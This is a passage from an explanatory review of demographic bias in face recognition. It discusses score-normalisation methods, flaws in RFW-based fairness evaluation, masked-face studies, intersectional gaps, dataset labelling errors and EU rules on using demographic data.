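A developer can also leave both the image and the network alone and correct the score. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, sort training embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces, without demographic labels. For each cluster they find the threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and they find a global threshold, thr_G, in the same way. When the system compares faces i and j, it corrects their score s:

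ŝ = s − ½ [(thr_i − thr_G) + (thr_j − thr_G)]

The first two rows below use the paper's own numbers, and the last two are invented. The global threshold is 0.60.

| Pair | Score | Cluster thresholds | Corrected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70 | Non-match becomes match |
| Same person | 0.90 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80 | Still a match |
| Strangers | 0.65 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.55 | Match becomes non-match |
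| Strangers | 0.45 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.55 | Still a non-match |

(The paper gives 0.7 for the second corrected score, an arithmetic slip.)

When both faces belong to the same cluster, the corrected score passes the global threshold exactly when the original score passes that cluster's own threshold. The system therefore in effect applies many thresholds, although the operator sees only one.

The results depended on the network used. On Adience, a set of everyday photographs, the false non-match rate with FaceNet fell from 51.3% to 26.0% for men and from 38.4% to 28.2% for women, so the gap between them shrank from 12.9 to 2.2 percentage points. With VGGFace, the gap grew from 0.7 to 5.2 points.

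Linghu and colleagues later normalised scores by demographic group in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024). This aligned the groups' impostor scores but pushed their genuine scores further apart. The invented groups A and B from the explanation of thresholds show why. Lowering all of group B's scores by 0.05 makes its average impostor score equal to group A's. But both groups had an average genuine score of 0.70, and group B's drops to 0.65.

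### What RFW accuracy leaves out

Singh and colleagues chart the accuracy of published methods on the four racial subsets of RFW and conclude that newer algorithms are fairer. Wang and Deng's results are consistent with this, but RFW is too small to measure much further progress. Each subset has 6,000 pairs, so a method with a true accuracy of 95% on all four groups would still show a spread of about 0.3 percentage points by chance. Wang and Deng's lowest spread, for Softmax with race-specific margins trained on Balancedface, is already 0.20.

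A more serious objection is that researchers usually compute RFW accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, chosen to maximise that group's accuracy, as Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. A deployed system normally has one threshold for everyone.

The difference can hide a bias completely. Group A again has an impostor average of 0.20 and a genuine average of 0.70, and a new group C has averages that are both 0.05 higher. Each group has an accuracy of 99.4% at its own best threshold, so the test shows no bias. But group C has 4.6 times as many false matches as group A at a shared threshold of 0.50.

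Linghu and colleagues retrained or reimplemented several methods under the same conditions and tested them with one threshold. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. These are some of their RFW results after training on Balancedface:

| Network and method | Genuine pairs accepted | Inequality in FMR | Inequality in FNMR | Spread of accuracy |
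|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, ArcFace | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| with cluster-based normalisation | 74.2% | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| with group-based normalisation | 75.3% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| with the 2026 method | 74.7% | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 100 layers, ArcFace | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| with cluster-based normalisation | 75.7% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| with group-based normalisation | 76.1% | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
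| with the 2026 method | 75.8% | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

The larger ArcFace network is fairer than the smaller one when judged by the spread of accuracy across groups, but less fair when judged by false matches at a single threshold. It is also less fair by false matches on two other test sets. Normalising scores by group leaves the spread unchanged, because group-specific thresholds already absorb any shift in a group's scores. The spread is the usual measure of fairness, but it therefore doesn't reflect any improvement in the problem that normalisation was designed to solve.

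### The 2026 contrastive method

ArcFace compares each embedding with the centre of a person, but a working system compares embeddings with each other, and its false matches come from the few strangers who look most alike. Linghu and colleagues therefore added a second loss that compares images directly. For an image a, with P the other images of the same person and N a selection of strangers, it is

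L_sup = −(1/|P|) Σ_(p∈P) log [ e^(s·cos(a,p)) / Σ_(x∈P∪N) e^(s·cos(a,x)) ]

The loss pulls images of the same person together and pushes strangers apart, and the most similar strangers have by far the most influence. With s set to 64, as in the experiments, a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 has about 600 times the weight of one at 0.4. In DeSCon-Hard, the version in the table, N contains the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group. The method needs demographic labels only during training.

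The RFW figures for false matches are fragile. All the published values lie close to odd multiples of 1/33, which is what the Gini formula gives when four groups of equal size share only 11 false matches. A split of 6, 4, 1 and 0 gives an inequality of 0.64, and moving one false match to make the split 5, 5, 1 and 0 lowers it to 0.58. A single false match could therefore account for the difference between ArcFace and DeSCon-Hard on the smaller network.

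The main evidence for DeSCon-Hard is that it had lower inequality in false matches than ArcFace in all eight of Linghu and colleagues' comparisons that used ArcFace's loss as the base. These covered three test sets, two network sizes and two training sets. The reduction varied widely. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, a test set balanced by ethnicity and gender, inequality fell only from 0.44 to 0.42 with the smaller network but from 0.64 to 0.34 with the larger one. Two simpler versions of the method, which did not single out the most similar strangers, sometimes did worse than ArcFace.

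### Whether a method carries over to other groups

Singh and colleagues warn that most methods for reducing bias in face recognition target one demographic attribute and may not work for others. They cite a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, whose own method penalises differences in false positives between individual images and so does not depend on a particular set of groups.

Terhörst and colleagues' experiments support the warning. They compared their score correction with an earlier method, also from a team led by Terhörst, that replaces the similarity function with a small neural network trained to reduce ethnic bias. The earlier method reduced ethnic disparities in all four tests but increased gender disparities in all six. With FaceNet, the gender disparity grew by between 18% and 86%, depending on the dataset.

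## Which problems did the survey call open, and where do they stand?

Singh and colleagues end their survey with five open problems. Researchers have since learned more about how large these problems are than about how to solve them.

### Covered faces

Singh and colleagues wrote the survey while mask mandates were in force. Researchers had built several databases of masked faces, but these contained little demographic information, so few studies could test whether masks reduced recognition accuracy more for some groups than for others.

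Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, ran such a test on RFW. They used software to cover one face in each pair with an item such as a mask or sunglasses, and in a harsher version they sometimes added a second item. They tested four recognition networks trained only on uncovered faces.

In the table, the gap is the largest difference in either FMR or FNMR between any two ethnic groups, in percentage points. The Gini score combines the Gini coefficients of the two error rates. The three figures in each cell are for uncovered faces, faces covered by one item, and faces covered by one or two items.

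| Network and training set | Gap | Gini score |
|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, Balancedface | 7, 11, 11 | 0.29, 0.17, 0.13 |
| 34 layers, Globalface | 4, 11, 15 | 0.25, 0.17, 0.16 |
| 50 layers, Balancedface | 6, 9, 12 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.15 |
| 50 layers, Globalface | 4, 9, 10 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.15 |

Covering faces made every network less fair by the first measure and fairer by the second. The two measures give opposite results because covering a face raises error rates for everyone. For example, if one group's FNMR rises from 4% to 20% and another's from 8% to 28%, the gap grows from 4 to 8 points while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. The gap is the better measure here because it shows how much more often the system fails people in one group than in the other. Accuracy fell most for African faces in every test.

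Mamede and colleagues also looked for a cause. For each wrong decision, they identified the pixels that most influenced the score and calculated what share of them lay on the added item, which carries no information about the person's identity. Among false non-matches, this share was higher for African faces. That fits the larger loss of accuracy on those faces, but it doesn't prove that the network failed because the item influenced the score.

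*Mask-up* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2024) tested four commercial and nine open-source systems on 14,722 images with digitally added masks. In the simpler test, each system compared a photograph with a masked copy of it. Amazon's system accepted between 97.8% and 100% of these pairs, depending on the dataset and mask, and the largest gap between groups was about six percentage points. ArcFace had a gap of 87 points between Latino men in surgical masks and Black men in N95 masks.

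Both results need qualifying. The simpler test contained only genuine pairs, so a system that declared every pair a match would have scored 100%. Jaiswal and colleagues also set Amazon's threshold at 80% confidence, following police practice, although Amazon recommends 99%. The ArcFace figure mixes the effects of race and the mask, since ArcFace's overall accuracy on that dataset was 67% with N95 masks and 79% with surgical masks. The commercial system Face++ provides a cleaner comparison, with a gap of 57 points between white and Black men wearing the same blue cloth mask.

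In a harder test, the systems had to match a masked face to different photographs of the same person. Amazon's accuracy was still 88% to 92%, but Microsoft's was only 11% to 14%. Human review, which Amazon recommends for important decisions, may not help much. When 85 volunteers did a similar task without a time limit, they matched an average of only about eight faces out of 20.

The problem is therefore much better documented than when the survey appeared, but neither study tests a way to reduce the bias.

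### Intersectional subgroups

Singh and colleagues warn that a model can be fair to women as a whole and still be biased against older darker-skinned women. Averages can hide this kind of bias. For example, suppose a system is right for 95% of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, but only 85% of dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. If the four groups are equal in size, accuracy is 90% for women, men, light-skinned people and dark-skinned people alike.

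NIST's figures for West African women over 65, given earlier, show that gaps between groups defined by several traits at once can be very large. Sarridis and colleagues (2023) analysed RFW results by race, gender and age together and also found especially unequal errors for some combinations, including African women over 60.

But RFW is a poor test for such groups. *SensitiveLoss* (2020), a paper on reducing bias, reports that women make up less than 10% of the people in RFW's African subset and about 35% in the other three. That leaves fewer than 300 African women of any age, and far fewer over 60. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the dataset, reported similar gender distributions across the races. If *SensitiveLoss* is right, RFW's racial comparisons are partly comparisons of men with women. Since recognition tends to be less accurate for women,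 the shortage of African women may make the racial gap look smaller than it is.

Some of the largest gaps in *Mask-up* were between men and women of the same race. In the harder test, the open-source system VGG-Face had a 57-point gap between white men and white women, and Microsoft's system had a 19-point gap between Black men and Black women. Comparing races alone would have missed both gaps. These figures are rough because each race-and-gender group contained only 20 celebrities and the groups at the two extremes wore different masks.

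Sample size is a basic obstacle. Mittal and colleagues' list of subgroups for face datasets, given earlier, yields 1,620 combinations of sex, ethnicity, skin tone and age. A dataset with ten people in each combination would need 16,200 people, more than RFW contains.

Researchers can now measure intersectional bias in large groups, but reducing it is harder. Terhörst and colleagues showed experimentally that a method that narrows gaps between ethnic groups can widen the gap between men and women.

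### Fairness against accuracy

A method that reduces bias may lower accuracy for the groups that dominated the training data, and Singh and colleagues describe avoiding this loss as a challenge. An experiment in the paper that introduced RFW, which the survey cites, suggests that the loss is avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained the same 34-layer ArcFace network on different sets of faces and tested it on RFW (accuracies in percent):

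| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, about 85% Caucasian | 92.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Balanced, 3,500 people per race | 93.9 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| 7,000 people of the tested race only | 93.7 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

With balanced data, accuracy rose for every group, including Caucasians. Part of the gain may come from the balanced set's larger size, since it had 14,000 people and CASIA-WebFace had 10,000. The last row has a more informative result. For three of the four races, training on 3,500 people of that race mixed with people of other races worked at least as well as training on 7,000 people of that race alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that faces of different races share low-level features, so training on one group helps the network with the others.

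Accuracy is more likely to suffer when developers balance a dataset by removing images. Kotwal and Marcel warn that this can discard large amounts of good data. Mamede and colleagues' results on uncovered faces also favour quantity. Networks trained on Globalface, which has two million images in unequal groups, had a smaller spread of accuracy than those trained on the 1.3 million images of Balancedface (0.66 against 1.07 with 34 layers, and 0.72 against 0.99 with 50). Wang and Deng found the opposite with ArcFace. The two teams trained and tested their networks differently, so their results do not settle whether size or balance matters more.

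In the 2023 study cited earlier, Dooley and colleagues looked for better network architectures instead of better data. They trained many existing networks with different settings, then used a search algorithm to vary a promising design's building blocks, loss function and training settings. The algorithm searched for low error and a small gap between groups, and kept each candidate that no other candidate beat on both. On two large face datasets, the resulting networks were more accurate and fairer than existing architectures and methods for reducing bias.

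A developer can therefore sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness by replacing a design that was chosen for accuracy alone. But among the best networks, where none is better than another on both measures, the developer may still have to choose between a little more accuracy and a little more fairness.

### The databases, and errors in the survey's table

The survey's only table lists 16 databases, with the number of people and images in each and whether it has labels for identity, gender, race and age. Only MORPH has all four labels. FairFace and UTKFace have all but identity, so they cannot be used to measure false matches between people.

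Several entries are wrong or doubtful:

| Database | In the survey | In other papers |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 40,607 people, 11,430 images | 11,430 people, 40,607 images |
| DiveFace, ethnic groups | Caucasian, European, Asian | East Asian; sub-Saharan African and South Asian; European and American |
| DiveFace, images | 72,000 | More than 120,000 |
| AgeDB | No gender labels | Gender labels |

The RFW figures are in the wrong columns. The four test subsets listed by Wang and colleagues add up to 11,430 people and 40,607 images, and *FaceX-Zoo* (2021), a software toolbox for face recognition, gives the same totals. The survey's list of groups for DiveFace leaves out African and South Asian people, whom Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, placed together in one of the dataset's three groups. The survey's image count for DiveFace is more defensible, because the dataset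 has 24,000 people with at least three images each, and *SensitiveLoss* also counts three per person, which gives 72,000. The correction for AgeDB comes from a later paper by three of the survey's authors.

These errors don't undermine the survey's main criticism that databases define ethnic groups inconsistently and hide variation within them. DiveFace puts Indian and African people in one group, RFW separates them, and FairFace uses seven groups. How researchers assign the labels is also a problem. RFW's creators identified Asian and Indian people by nationality but used Face++ to estimate who was Caucasian or African, checking some uncertain images by hand. In the same paper, they found that Face++'s face matching was less accurate for African faces (87.5%) than for Caucasian ones (93.9%). They also drew the images from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft discontinued over privacy violations,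 according to the 2022 catalogue *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*.

Mittal, Singh and Vatsa went on to examine such problems more systematically with colleagues. In their paper on responsible datasets, Mittal and colleagues scored 52 face datasets and eight sets of chest X-rays. The fairness score is

F = Σᵢ (rᵢ × vᵢ) + l

where i runs over sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. Here rᵢ is inclusivity, as defined earlier, and vᵢ measures how evenly the dataset covers the subgroups it has (1 means perfectly evenly). The last term, l, is 1 if people reported their own labels, 0.67 if a classifier assigned them and 0.33 if an observer did. For example, a dataset that is 80% male and 20% female has an inclusivity of 0.67 for sex and an evenness of 0.72, which adds 0.48 to its score.

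The maximum score is 5, but the average was 0.96, and the highest-scoring dataset, UTKFace, reached only 2.71. A low score does not always mean unbalanced data, because a dataset without demographic labels scores zero even if its faces are well balanced. The formula also scores each attribute separately, so a dataset in which all the women are young and all the men are old could still score well on both sex and age.

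Mittal and colleagues also scored each dataset out of three, with one point each for institutional approval, consent from the people pictured, and a way for them to have their data corrected or removed. They gave 89% of the datasets no more than one point, and only Casual Conversations earned all three. Meta, where three of the paper's authors worked, made that dataset, though the criteria are simple enough for others to check.

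A third score, for privacy, falls as a dataset includes more kinds of sensitive labels. Adding labels for race or gender can therefore raise the fairness score but lower the privacy score. Mittal and colleagues call this the "fairness-privacy paradox" and leave it unsolved.

Two newer datasets address some of the survey's criticisms. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides Indian faces by the country's 28 states and eight union territories. It has 7,200 images, 100 of men and 100 of women for each state or territory, including altered copies where there were too few originals. A second version doubles the total by adding copies with changed colours.

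They used the dataset to test models that link pictures with text. When they searched for an "Indian person", five of the 36 regions supplied 45% to 50% of the top 500 results for several families of models. An even split would have given those five regions about 14%. Some north-eastern states supplied less than 0.5% each.

Mohsin and colleagues then removed from the models' embeddings the information that best distinguished the states, and the results became more even. Their follow-up test, in which models labelled faces from 11 states "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate", is less convincing. Most of the altered models scored close to 100%, but all the faces were Indian, so a model that called everyone Indian would have scored 100%. IndicFairFace also has no identity labels, so it cannot be used to test whether face recognition works equally well across India.

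Sony AI's FHIBE dataset (2025) addresses consent by using images of people who agreed to take part. Mohsin and colleagues list about 10,000 images of 1,900 people from 81 countries. That averages only about 23 people per country, too few to estimate error rates reliably for most national groups.

The databases have improved more in consent and documentation than in labels. A large, consent-based dataset with identities and detailed demographic labels would help with several of the problems the survey called open, but the people in it would have to reveal more about themselves.

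### Missing demographic labels

Singh and colleagues write that existing methods assume demographic labels are available during training, although privacy rules may prevent developers from collecting or using them. But two of the methods the survey cites do without such labels: Terhörst and colleagues' score normalisation, which the survey calls unsupervised, and Amini and colleagues' face detector.

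FairCal, a 2022 method by Salvador and colleagues, extends the clustering in Terhörst and colleagues' method. It groups similar embeddings, then uses pairs labeled as the same person or different people to estimate how likely a match is at each score within each cluster. For a new pair, it combines the estimates from the two faces' clusters. If a score of 0.50 means a 90% chance of a match in one cluster and 60% in the other, and the clusters count equally, the pair gets 75%. The operator then applies one threshold to these probabilities, which should be comparable across people even where the raw scores are not.

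Other methods still need some demographic labels, but fewer. SensitiveNets, which Morales and colleagues introduced along with DiveFace, removes information about gender and ethnicity from embeddings. It needs demographic labels to learn what to remove, but they can come from a separate, much smaller dataset than the one used for recognition.

Wang and colleagues' method for RFW addresses a different shortage, the lack of identity labels for non-Caucasian faces. It first trains a network on about 468,000 labelled images of Caucasian faces. It then links unlabelled faces that look very similar, treats each linked cluster as one person and continues training on these provisional identities. The best version raised accuracy on African faces from 85.1% to 91.4%. However, the developer still has to sort the training images by race.

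A developer still needs demographic labels to test a method that doesn't need them for training. Without these labels, the developer cannot calculate error rates by group or tell whether the method worked.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a narrow permission for developers of high-risk systems. They may use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once the bias has been corrected.

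This permission does not cover face recognition systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems.
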